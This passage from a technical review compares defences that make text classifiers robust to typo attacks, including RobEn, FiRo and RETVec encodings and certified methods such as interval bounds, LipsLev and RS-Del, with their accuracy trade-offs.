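Under the original rules, two words can share a typo only if they have the same first letter and the same last letter. No two of the words "at", "it", "an", "as", "cat" and "hat" do, so in a vocabulary of only these six, each would have its own code. If the attacker can make one edit anywhere in a word, every pair shares at least one spelling. The table lists a shared spelling for each pair.

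| | it | an | as | cat | hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **at** | it | an | as | cat | hat |
| **it** | | in | is | cit | hit |
| **an** | | | as | can | han |
| **as** | | | | cas | has |
| **cat** | | | | | hat |

The number of edges has risen from 0 to 15, the maximum for six words. Perfect stability would now require all six words to share one code.

The same thing happens throughout the short words of English. Any two two-letter words share a typo, which combines the first letter of one with the second letter of the other. Deleting the last letter of a three-letter word leaves a two-letter string, and some two-letter word with the same first letter can become that string by one replacement. Nearly all words of up to three letters therefore end up in a single connected component, and longer words join it through chains. For example, "bad" and "god" can both become "bod", and adding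 an "o" to "god" gives "good". The encoding would then give "a bad film" and "a good film" the same codes, although one edit per word can't make the two texts identical.

Agglomerative clustering could keep "bad" and "good" apart, but the encoding would be less stable. If the six words in the table had separate codes, an attacker could reach all six codes from "cat". "At" and "hat" are one edit away, and "cit", "can" and "cas" would get the codes of the more frequent words "it", "an" and "as". Under the original rules, "cat" has one reachable code in this small vocabulary. Fourteen words with two reachable codes each give 16,384 combinations, more than the 10,000 at which Jones and colleagues stopped, so the exact calculation of robust accuracy would fail on many ordinary sentences.

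Some of the extra loss would come from the task itself. "It is no good" and "It is so good" differ only in the first letter of one word. The original rules don't let an attacker turn one into the other, but an attacker who can change outer letters can. No classifier, with or without an encoding, can then be robustly right on both.

Edits to spaces cause a different problem. RobEn encodes each word separately, which works only if the attacker can't change where words begin and end. Deleting the space turns both "as it" and "a sit" into "asit", so a perfectly stable encoding would need the same code for all three. It would have to group sequences of words, which far outnumber single words. Ignoring spaces would make the encoding stable against this edit, but it would also merge "he is not able" with "he is notable".

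Jones and colleagues seem to be the only ones who have measured accuracy after rebuilding the components, and they did so for attackers who may only reorder inner letters. The loss was smaller there because no chains form. Allowing edits to outer letters as well would keep every existing edge and add many more, so the components could only grow. The loss of standard accuracy would very probably exceed the 13.5 points measured for the original components, perhaps by a lot, because many short words would merge.

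Defending against punctuation and look-alike letters should reduce accuracy much less. A fixed rule can remove a dollar sign from the middle of a word or turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one before the encoding is applied, and few tasks depend on the difference. But an attacker could still change the outer letters, and changing first letters alone overturned 88.93% of RobEn's correct answers.

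## Encodings that keep more of the text

Some of RobEn's ten-point loss on unaltered text is avoidable, because RobEn merges words that an attacker can't confuse and ignores the words around them. Two designs from 2023 are meant to keep more of the text, though neither offers a guarantee like RobEn's. FiRo, by Nguyen and Chen, uses the neighbouring words to pick each output word from a short list of similar words. RETVec, from a team at Google, gives similar spellings similar numbers without merging any words.

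### Choosing from a short list

FiRo outputs ordinary text, as a spelling corrector does, and has the same 100,000-word vocabulary as RobEn. It first turns the spelling of the word at position i into a list of numbers, hᵢ, which joins three parts: one for the first letter, one for the last letter and an average over the letters in between. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change the average. FiRo then mixes in the words on either side:

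$$c_i=\alpha h_i+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)(h_{i-1}+h_{i+1})$$

Here α is a single weight, which FiRo learns in training.

Next, FiRo lists all the vocabulary words within one edit of the input word, always fewer than 100, and outputs the one that best matches cᵢ. For "aut", the list includes "at" and "aunt". After "my", FiRo can choose "aunt", whereas RobEn gives "aut" the same code in every sentence.

An attacker can misspell the context too, so FiRo uses only one word on each side. A typo can therefore affect at most three output words. Nguyen and Chen also tried attention, which learns how much weight to give each surrounding word. Attention made FiRo less robust, whether it covered the whole text or only the immediate neighbours. Removing context also lowered accuracy.

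The sentence about Alex Trebek shows what both earlier defences do to text that nobody has attacked. In the original version that Nguyen and Chen give, Trebek, host of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, is recovering in Los Angeles after a minor heart attack. The table lists the words that at least one defence changed, apart from changes in capitalisation.

| Original word | RobEn | Typo corrector |
|---|---|---|
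| Alex | alex | (unknown) |
| Trebek | think | (unknown) |
| host | heart | host |
| Jeopardy | jeopardy | (unknown) |
| recovering | recovering | (unknown) |
| minor | mother | minor |
| Los | less | a los |

Each defence loses four words. The corrector has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, which is probably why even "recovering" is missing. Its gaps at least show the classifier that something is missing, while RobEn's "heart" looks like a word the writer chose. (The extra "a" before "los" may be a slip in the article, since the corrector outputs one word for each input word.)

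### Two scores for an encoding

To compare the defences, Nguyen and Chen made ten noisy copies of each text, with more misspelt words in each successive copy. Let Z be the list of outputs for the original text x and its copies, L the number of words in an output, and uniq(Z) the set of different outputs in Z. The two scores are

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[z_i=x_i]$$

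$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{|Z|+1-|\mathrm{uniq}(Z)|}{|Z|}$$

Fidelity is the average share of output words that match the original. Robustness is 1 if all the outputs are identical and falls as the number of distinct outputs grows. It equals 1 + 1/|Z| minus the share of distinct outputs, so it is roughly the reverse of Pruthi and colleagues' sensitivity. The last column below converts robustness into the average number of distinct outputs for the original and its ten copies.

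| Defence | Fidelity | Robustness | Different outputs out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobEn, agglomerative clusters | 0.678 | 0.931 | 1.8 |
| Typo corrector with unknown-word token | 0.863 | 0.811 | 3.1 |
| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 | 1.4 |

FiRo has the best score on both measures, but the fidelity score counts replaced words rather than lost information. An encoding that gave every word its own arbitrary code would score 0, although it would keep all the differences between words. RobEn's 0.678 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the information is gone. BERT does have to relearn what RobEn's replacements stand for, but not FiRo's. BERT trained on ordinary text was nearly as accurate on FiRo's output as BERT trained on that output.

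### Where RobEn still does better

Nguyen and Chen also attacked the defences on the six GLUE tasks from the RobEn experiment, altering up to seven words per text. In one test, they used an attack program to find typos that fooled plain BERT, then gave the altered texts to the defended classifiers. FiRo had the highest average accuracy. In the other test, the program could query the defence and BERT together. With BERT trained on ordinary text, FiRo did better than RobEn when the program altered up to five words, and RobEn did better when it altered more. With BERT trained on processed text, FiRo led only up to three words.

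This fits the earlier finding that an attacker needs to edit at most four words to do the worst possible damage to RobEn. But further edits do give the attacker more chances against FiRo.

FiRo has the higher robustness score but loses to RobEn under a heavy attack. This can happen because the score averages over random typos, while an attacker looks for the worst ones. The invented example below uses two defences and a twenty-word text.

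| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Words with at least one harmful spelling | 20 | 1 |
| Share of such a word's spellings that are harmful | 1% | 25% |
| Words changed by ten random typos, on average | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Words changed by an attacker who edits one word | 1 | 1 |
| Words changed by an attacker who edits seven words | 7 | 1 |

A looks slightly more stable under random typos, but an attacker with seven edits can change seven words of A's output and only one of B's. RobEn resembles B, because most words have only one reachable code. FiRo probably resembles A, although Nguyen and Chen didn't count the harmful spellings of each word.

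The attack figures may also overstate FiRo's accuracy. They come from a beam search, which overstated RobEn's accuracy only slightly in 2020 because the attacker had few codes to choose from. FiRo allows more different outputs, so a beam search is likely to miss more of the typos that would fool the classifier. Under a better attack, RobEn might overtake FiRo after fewer edits.

### When the missing word is the answer

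Losing words is especially harmful in named-entity recognition, where a program marks the names of people, places and organisations. An encoding that turns "Trebek" into "think" removes a name the program should find.

Nguyen and Chen tested the defences on CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for this task. FiRo found a larger share of the names than the other defences at every level from zero to seven altered words. It also had the highest F1, a score that penalises both missed names and false ones. RobEn and the corrector with the unknown-word token did badly. The corrector that passes unknown words through did well on unaltered text, where it keeps the names, but got worse quickly as typos increased. The attacker in this test could not query the defences, so the result doesn't show whether FiRo would keep its lead against a stronger attacker that could.

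FiRo also makes many mistakes on real typos. On 53,154 passages from GitHub, 51% of its corrections were right and it repaired 46% of the errors. The pass-through corrector's figures were 31% and 30%. Some of these errors are more than one edit away from the intended word, so FiRo's short list doesn't contain that word.

### Giving similar spellings similar numbers

RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the tokenizer and the embedding table for its vocabulary. It encodes characters with a fixed code, then uses a small network to turn the coded word into 256 numbers.

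The code starts from each character's Unicode number and writes it in binary with 24 digits. The table leaves out the leading zeros.

| Character | Unicode number | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Latin a | 97 | 1100001 |
| Latin e | 101 | 1100101 |
| Cyrillic а | 1072 | 10000110000 |

One encoding joins the binary codes of a word's first 16 characters into a string of 384 bits. Words that differ within those 16 characters get different encodings, and there are no unknown words. But the encoding does little to protect against typos. Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" look alike but have quite different codes, and adding a letter near the start of a word shifts everything after it.

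The network has to learn that such differences rarely matter. It is tiny, with about 230,000 parameters. Bursztein and colleagues trained it on 88.8 million words from 157 languages and 8.9 million random strings. They made twenty versions of each, sixteen of them with typos. They used 22 kinds of typo, including look-alike letters, changes of case, added emoji, and letters added at the beginning or end. Each word in a training batch appeared in two versions, and training rewarded the network for giving those versions similar numbers and different words dissimilar ones.

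An encoding can't always place typos close to the intended word while keeping different words far apart. For example, "trail" should be close to "trial" if it is a typo, but far from it if the writer meant "trail". RobEn has to merge such words completely, whereas RETVec can place them near each other so that the classifier can still use whatever difference remains.

(Other encoders build resemblance in from the start. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2020 translation system that draws each character as a small picture and uses the pixels as its numbers. Characters that look alike then get similar numbers without any training on typos.)

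### RETVec's accuracy with and without typos

Bursztein and colleagues trained small classifiers from scratch with RETVec and with four alternatives: a list of whole words, two subword tokenizers, and fastText, which can represent an unlisted word using its letter fragments. Each pair of figures in the table shows the best alternative's accuracy, then RETVec's, averaged over three types of network. The typos are random.

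| Dataset | No typos | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, English | 92.8% / 92.6% | 91.6% / 91.6% | 59.7% / 81.2% |
| Yelp reviews, English | 94.1% / 92.7% | 92.8% / 91.6% | 75.6% / 80.9% |
| Amazon reviews, six languages | 92.7% / 92.9% | 91.6% / 92.0% | 75.0% / 86.1% |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 51 languages | 70.0% / 73.2% | 58.8% / 65.7% | 29.6% / 43.5% |

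RETVec loses little or no accuracy on unaltered text. Its loss on Yelp is smaller than the table suggests, since another table in the article lists its accuracy there as 93.6%. It has a large advantage when every word contains a typo. At a more ordinary typo rate of 20%, it matches fastText on news and is slightly less accurate on Yelp. The article's introduction claims up to 15% more resilience at that rate, but RETVec's lead over the best alternative is at most 6.9 points.

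The comparison also included attacks on 1,000 news texts by three programs that choose their edits. These are the attack accuracies for a small version of BERT.

| Encoder | No attack | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | Attack by Pruthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 89.4% | 9.8% | 3.3% | 83.6% |
| Subwords, SentencePiece | 89.8% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 70.8% |
| Subwords, byte-pair encoding | 90.8% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 78.2% |
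| fastText | 92.6% | 22.9% | 18.1% | 80.5% |
| RETVec, character code only | 93.0% | 30.8% | 38.9% | 82.2% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 30.1% | 40.5% | 84.6% |

RETVec did best in all but one column, yet TextBugger still overturned 68% of its correct answers. The last two rows show the gap between random and chosen typos again. On news texts with a random typo in every word, the trained network raised accuracy from 68.5% to 81.2%. Against TextBugger, it made no improvement over the character code alone. (For another type of network, the article lists identical results for TextBugger and DeepWordBug with every encoder, which looks like a copying error.)

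Bursztein and colleagues also trained a full-sized BERT from scratch with each encoder and tested it on GLUE. On the six tasks in the RobEn experiment, the average score was 84.1 with RETVec and 83.9 with SentencePiece, so RETVec did not lower the average, whereas RobEn had lowered it by ten points. The two experiments used different models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. RETVec did lose 2.8 points on CoLA, a task outside those six in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The answer often depends on one letter, as in "she walk" and "she walks", so an encoding that plays down small differences in spelling could plausibly reduce accuracy on this task.

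### What Google measured in Gmail

Google (2023) announced in a November blog post that RETVec had replaced the previous encoder in Gmail's spam classifier. According to the post, the spam detection rate improved by 38%, the false positive rate (legitimate mail marked as spam) fell by 19.4%, and the model's use of TPUs, Google's AI chips, fell by 83%. The post gives no absolute rates.

The research article describes what seems to be the same 38% differently. Google's engineers trained a version of the spam filter with RETVec in place of SentencePiece and tested it on internal data. With the false positive rate held at 0.80%, the new version caught about 0.51 percentage points more of the spam, which was 38% of what the old version had missed. The old version must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam (0.51/0.38) and the new one about 0.8%, so the detection rate rose from roughly 98.7%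 to 99.2%. That gain is useful for a service of Gmail's size, but it is much smaller than a 38% increase in the detection rate.

Neither account shows how much of the improvement comes from resistance to typos. The test data were real spam, some of it presumably disguised, but the results don't separate disguised messages from the rest. RETVec also handles many languages better than SentencePiece, which could have helped by itself. The Gmail figures are good evidence that a filter can adopt such an encoder without losing accuracy on ordinary mail, but weak evidence about robust accuracy.

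### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

Later designs train the character encoder together with the rest of the model. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) use a small network to turn each word's characters into a single list of numbers, which a much larger language model then processes. They trained versions comparable to subword models of up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with the same data and computing budget.

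At the largest size, Neitemeier and colleagues' new model averaged 49.2% over 17 tests and the subword model averaged 47.7%. Four of the tests are versions of one task, predicting the last word of a passage, and without them the new model is about 0.4 points behind, so the two are roughly equal on unaltered text. When the researchers scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, the new model lost less accuracy at every size. When the text was in capitals, the subword model lost three times as much accuracy as the new model.

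*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) lets the model learn where to divide the text. Its best version averaged 58.2% on seven tests, compared with 55.5% for a subword model that used the same amount of computation, so at these sizes a model no longer has to lose accuracy on clean text to read characters. It was also more accurate on altered text, although its training included no added noise.

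*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (August 2026) supports the idea that subword tokenizers cause much of the damage from typos. It compares a character-level model with three subword models, all trained the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. Under character noise, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean performance, while the subword models kept 49–55%. When the noise affected whole words instead, all four kept 85–90%.

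Other results are less impressive. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of 29.00% for a new byte-level model on clean and altered versions of HellaSwag, compared with 27.73% for an ordinary one. The task is to choose the best of four endings to a passage, so neither model is far above the 25% expected from guessing. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps subword tokens but computes each token's vector from its letters. After a single typo, the model's top prediction stayed the same 8.2 points more often than with ordinary tokens, in a test of one trained model of each kind.

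Combining characters into larger units still loses some detail. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, found that models that do this are consistently worse at manipulating individual characters than models that process bytes throughout. The models that combine characters are faster, so they trade detail for speed rather than for robustness.

Fixed rules can be enough to handle look-alike and invisible characters, but their benefit depends on when a developer applies them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, converts look-alikes to standard letters and deletes invisible characters. This helped when applied to the texts to be classified, but cleaning the training texts as well removed the disguised examples the detector could have learned from.

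Apart from RETVec's attack tests, the robustness figures for these encoders come from random or preset changes to the text. Like FiRo's robustness score, they are weak evidence of how an encoder would perform against an attacker who can search for the worst edit.

### Why the guarantee disappears

RobEn's robust accuracy can be calculated exactly because many spellings share one code and each word's code is independent of the other words. FiRo's output for a word also depends on the neighbouring words. In "The movie was miserable", its output for "was" depends on the spellings of "movie", "was" and "miserable", which have about 5.5 million combinations (182 × 78 × 390) under the per-word attack. RobEn's code for "was" depends only on that word's 78 spellings. FiRo's outputs for neighbouring words also depend on some of the same spellings, so the possible outputs for a sentence can't be worked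 out by listing each word's outputs separately and multiplying.

RETVec doesn't assign a shared code to a word and its misspellings, so "miserable" and its 389 misspellings can produce 390 different vectors. These vectors may be close together, but closeness alone doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give them the same label. Attacks on RETVec therefore give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

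Both designs therefore gave up a guarantee to keep more of the text. How much a developer loses depends on the attacker. Against an attacker who uses Charmer without restrictions, RobEn's guarantee gives no protection, while an encoder that keeps the text intact at least preserves accuracy on unaltered messages.

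## Classifiers with proofs of robustness to character edits

Three other methods prove that the classifier itself will not change its answer under any permitted edit, without the protective encoding that RobEn uses. Interval bounds give a range for every number inside the network, Lipschitz bounds limit how far one edit can move the scores, and random deletion classifies many shortened copies of the input and takes a vote. The methods differ widely in the edits they cover and in how much standard accuracy they lose.

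### Interval bounds

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) considered typos in which a neighbouring key replaces the right one. They allowed one possible replacement for each character and up to three replacements per text. Even with these limits, a film review can have as many as 1,436,026 permitted versions.

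Interval bounds can prove robustness without testing every permitted edit. The method calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each number the network computes, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no permitted edit can change the answer.

Most layers multiply their inputs by weights, add them up and add a constant b. The lowest result comes from the lowest inputs where the weight is positive and the highest inputs where it is negative. If l and u are the lower and upper limits of the inputs, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights, the new limits are

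$$l'=W^+l+W^-u+b,\qquad u'=W^+u+W^-l+b$$

Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so the method does the same to both limits.

For example, suppose x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. One layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes the correct label's margin, h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

| Quantity | Range from the rule | True range |
|---|---|---|
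| h₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The correct label always scores highest, because the margin equals 2x₂ + 0.5. But the proof fails because the rule allows h₁ to be 2 while h₂ is 3, a combination no input produces. The ranges form a box around the possible values that ignores how those values depend on each other.

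The error compounds with depth. If every layer formed the same sum and difference, with constants large enough to keep all the numbers positive, the ranges after ten layers would be 32 times as wide as the true ones. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

They also had to choose the starting box carefully. A separate range for every character would allow all the characters to change at once. They instead listed the texts with a single replacement and tripled each one's displacement from the original text x. A text with three replacements, whose displacements are d₁, d₂ and d₃, is then an average of three entries on the list:

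$$x+d_1+d_2+d_3=\tfrac13\big[(x+3d_1)+(x+3d_2)+(x+3d_3)\big]$$

The weighted sums in the first layer therefore lie between the lowest and highest values that the tripled entries produce. Computing these bounds takes one run of the first layer per entry, about 200 for the longest review, instead of 1.4 million runs of the whole network.

### What interval bounds cost

For an ordinary network, the ranges are usually too wide to prove anything, so Huang and colleagues trained networks to have narrow ones. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training added a second penalty when the worst scores in the box gave the wrong label. The weight on this second penalty rose gradually from 0 to 75%.

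The robust accuracies below are exact because the experimenters ran the finished classifiers on every permitted text. HotFlip is an attack program that replaces characters. The limit was three replacements for film reviews and two for news topics.

| Training | Reviews, standard | Reviews, HotFlip | Reviews, robust | News, standard | News, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
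| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

On film reviews, the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls from 74.9% to 25.8% when every permitted text is tried. Testing with HotFlip alone would make adversarial training look slightly better than interval training. The HotFlip search failed to find, for instance, that changing "seen" to "sern" made a classifier rate "you've seen them a million times" as favourable.

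Interval training lowered standard accuracy by 5.6 points on reviews and 1.9 on news, but raised robust accuracy by 62.8 and 22.0 points. By the break-even formula applied earlier to RobEn, it gives higher overall accuracy than ordinary training on both tasks once attackers alter about 8% of the texts. Huang and colleagues show the certified accuracies only in a graph, but describe them as comparable to the exact figures.

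That is a good result, but for a weak attacker. With one possible replacement per character, "beautiful" has only nine misspellings within one edit.

The method doesn't work for insertions and deletions. Deleting the "r" from "trial" moves every later letter of the text one place to the left, so a single edit can change the input at hundreds of positions. The deletion also shortens the text, but the rule needs a fixed number of inputs. The displacement from several edits is also no longer the sum of the displacements from each one, so tripling the single-edit displacements doesn't cover texts with three edits.

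*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* describes a partial fix. The method calculates the ranges only after the network has summed its results over all positions, at which point texts of any length produce a list of the same size. But it must first run the early layers on every text within one edit, up to 85,686 for one news item, and it can't certify robustness to more than one edit. For the paper's best news classifier, the method took about 32 seconds per text, slightly longer than running the whole classifier on every altered text, and it certified 29.10% of texts, although 62.07% were robust.

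### Lipschitz bounds

The same paper's own method, LipsLev, covers insertions, deletions and replacements anywhere in the text, including spaces and outer letters. It rests on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let g(S) be the margin between the right label's score and another label's score for a text S. A number G is a Lipschitz constant for this margin if

$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\,d(S,S')$$

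for all texts S and S′, where d is the Levenshtein distance. Each edit can then lower the margin by at most G, so the classifier withstands at least

$$k^*=\left\lfloor\frac{g(S)}{G}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With several labels, the smallest result counts.

LipsLev finds G by multiplying one constant per layer:

1. The constant for the character vectors is the most that one edit can change the sequence of vectors. It is either the length of the longest vector, for an insertion or deletion, or the largest distance between two vectors, for a replacement.
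2. A convolutional layer slides a window over the text and combines the vectors inside it. Each character falls within several windows, so the constant adds up the layer's greatest possible effect at each position in the window.
3. The last layer's constant measures how differently it weights the evidence for the two labels.

Suppose these constants are 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so G is 1.5. A news item whose score for "sport" is 3.2 above the next highest score is certified for two edits, since 3.2/1.5 is about 2.1. After two edits, the margin is still at least 0.2. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

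The product can be much larger than the true constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of such methods, prove the general rule that the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. It is smaller if the edit that affects one layer most isn't the one that affects the next layer most. Individual constants can be too high as well. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work had used 1 for the sigmoid, a common function in neural networks, when the exact value is ¼. That error alone would cut the certified distance to roughly a quarter. (LipsLev's networks use ReLU, whose constant really is 1.)

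### What Lipschitz bounds cost

Ordinary training produces a Lipschitz constant, G, far too large to certify anything. The paper compares several kinds of training on a validation sample from SST-2. One penalises a large G during training. LipsLev instead divides each layer's output by that layer's own constant, which keeps G at 1 or below.

| Training | G | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
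|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Light penalty on G | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| LipsLev | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |
| Heavy penalty on G | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| None (always the same answer) | 0 | 55.7% | 55.7% |

LipsLev lowers standard accuracy by 20.6 points here. Certified accuracy can mislead on its own. The classifier in the last row ignores the text, yet its certified accuracy is higher than that of any trained network in the table.

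On the AG-News topic dataset, the best version of LipsLev has a standard accuracy of 74.80% and a certified accuracy of 38.80% against one edit and 13.93% against two. The dataset has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 25% for any number of edits. LipsLev beats that for one edit but not for two. The paper gives no result for ordinary training on this dataset, but the ordinary network in the 2019 interval experiment reached 89.5% on the same task with a similar design, which suggests that LipsLev loses about 15 points of standard accuracy.

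The method works much better on long articles. On a collection of real and fake news stories, one version had a standard accuracy of 95.90% and certified 88.93% of the stories against one edit, 75.97% against two and 4.27% against ten. In AG-News and SST-2, the certified texts were also longer on average than the rest. LipsLev's network adds up evidence over the whole text, so the margin can grow with length while the limit on one edit's effect stays the same.

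### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) guarantees the result of a vote instead of analysing the network. (This Huang is not the lead author of the interval experiment.) The method makes thousands of copies of an input, deletes each character from each copy with probability p, and runs the classifier on every shortened copy. It then returns the most common label.

Let μ be the share of copies that get the winning label. Suppose an attacker replaces r characters. With probability pʳ, a copy loses all r of them, and the original and altered texts then produce the same shortened copies. At most a share 1 − μ of the original's copies voted for another label, so the winning label's share for the altered text is still at least

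$$p^r-(1-\mu)$$

The winner cannot change while this is above one half. Replacements turn out to be the worst case, so the same limit holds for any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions. Solving for r gives the certified distance:

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

If p is 0.9 and 90% of the copies agree, the certified distance is log 0.6/log 0.9 ≈ 4.8, which rounds down to four edits. The method has to estimate μ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

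The experiments use a classifier that detects malicious software in program files, and each edit affects a single byte. The last column below gives the certified distance if every copy gets the same label, calculated from the formula with μ = 1.

| Share of bytes deleted | Standard accuracy | Median certified distance | Highest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 98.9% | – | – |
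| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median certified distance is at or close to its maximum in every row, so the classifier gives almost all copies of a typical file the same label, and only more deletion can raise the distance. Deleting up to 99.5% of the file lowers standard accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Deleting 99.9% leaves too little of the file, and the loss jumps to 15.2 points. On a second collection of files, deleting 99% already lowered standard accuracy by 12 points.

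Huang and colleagues also set a different vote threshold for each label. Lowering the threshold for the malicious label means an attacker has to change more votes to get a malicious file through. At 99.5% deletion, this raised the median certified distance for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. A spam filter could do the same, since spammers have no reason to disguise legitimate mail as spam.

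Ordinary text can lose far fewer characters than a program file and still be usable. By the formula, the method must delete at least half of the characters to certify one edit, 71% to certify two and 93% to certify ten, even when the vote is unanimous. An average SST-2 review of 106 characters would be left with about 53, 31 and 7 characters, respectively. With 60% deletion, "The movie was miserable" might become "Teoi smsl".

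*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* includes a test of random deletion on text. With 90% of the characters deleted, the news classifier's standard accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and its certified accuracy against one edit was 4.60%. On SST-2, standard accuracy fell from 69.95% to 59.17%, but certified accuracy rose from 14.57% to 22.40%. The test is harsh because these classifiers, unlike those of Huang and colleagues, had not been trained on shortened texts, and because the deletion rate was higher than one or two edits require. A brief search found no test of character deletion on ordinary text that corrects both problems.

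### Deleting words or tokens

*CERT-ED* (2024) adapts the method to language by deleting whole words. Its guarantee covers a limited number of added, deleted or replaced words. On four of five datasets, it had higher accuracy and certified more altered texts per input than RanMASK, an earlier method that randomly changes the text.

One word edit covers any misspelling of a word. The change from "astounding" to "asto nding", which defeated RobEn, counts as two word edits because it replaces one word and adds another, so a guarantee for two word edits would cover it.

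But one word edit can also turn "He likes cats" into "He hates cats". If these sentences have different labels, they conflict in the same way as "trial" and "trail". Counting character edits instead would avoid this conflict at small distances, because "likes" and "hates" are three apart. A developer who switches from character edits to word edits to make a proof easier can create conflicts that typos did not cause.

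The same brief search found two certified text methods from 2025, but neither measures its guarantee in character edits. *AdaptDel* varies the share of tokens it deletes between inputs, since a rate that suits a long text may leave too little of a short one. According to its abstract, the median number of altered texts covered by the guarantee rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000, that amounts to about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million or more.

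*CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models, but only against replaced tokens. Its guarantee excludes many typos, because a misspelling such as "doctro" often changes the number of tokens a subword tokenizer produces.

### How the three methods compare

| | Interval bounds | LipsLev | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits covered | Replacement by a neighbouring key | Any insertion, deletion or replacement | Any insertion, deletion or replacement |
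| Suitable networks | Shallow ones | Convolutional ones, best with one layer | Any |
| Guarantee | Certain | Certain | Holds with chosen confidence |
| Work per input | One run of the first layer per single edit, then two passes | One run | Thousands of runs |
| Standard accuracy lost | 5.6 points on reviews, 1.9 on news | 20.6 points on SST-2 | 2.4 points on program files at 99.5% deletion |

The losses in the last row can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and the attackers differ. A film review has at most 206 versions within one edit in the interval experiment, counting the original, and up to 33,742 in the LipsLev experiment.

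All the proofs that apply to text cover far fewer edits than RobEn's, although LipsLev's cover edits to spaces and to the first and last letters of words, which RobEn does not protect.

### Loose proofs, small networks and the task

The LipsLev paper also tested every text within one edit of each original, so its results show how many texts are fragile and how many are robust but lack a proof of robustness. The table uses the version with the highest certified accuracy on each dataset. The fake news row is based on only 50 articles.

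| Dataset | Wrong as written | Some edit breaks it | Robust but unproved | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 25.2% | 12.7% | 23.3% | 38.8% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 30.3% | 24.5% | 26.5% | 18.7% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 25.4% | 7.1% | 36.1% | 31.4% |
| Fake news articles | 2.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 91.3% |

On long film reviews, the looseness of the proof accounts for more of the shortfall in certified accuracy than all the classifier's actual errors. The figures also explain the gap noted earlier between a news classifier's standard accuracy of 65.23% and its certified accuracy of 32.33%. Its robust accuracy is 47.87%, so about half the gap comes from the classifier's fragility and half from the looseness of the proof.

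Training a classifier to satisfy a loose proof can lower its standard accuracy, although the looseness alone doesn't change any predictions. LipsLev holds its estimate of G at 1. If the true constant is 0.5, the network is half as sensitive to edits as a constant of 1 would allow, which limits its ability to tell texts apart. Interval training has the same problem when it penalises a network for values in the box that no text can produce.

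Using small networks also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, an undefended BERT reaches about 93%, the ordinary one-layer network 87.2% and LipsLev 66.6%. The samples differ, but accuracy drops roughly six points with the smaller network and about 20 more with the limit on G. Extra layers don't help, at least with current training. In the LipsLev experiments, they lowered both standard and certified accuracy, perhaps because the training signal weakens as it passes back through layers with limited constants.

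The task itself can account for very little of the lost standard accuracy, since two news items on different topics will very rarely differ by a single edit. A better certified classifier could therefore recover nearly all of the estimated 15 points lost on AG-News.

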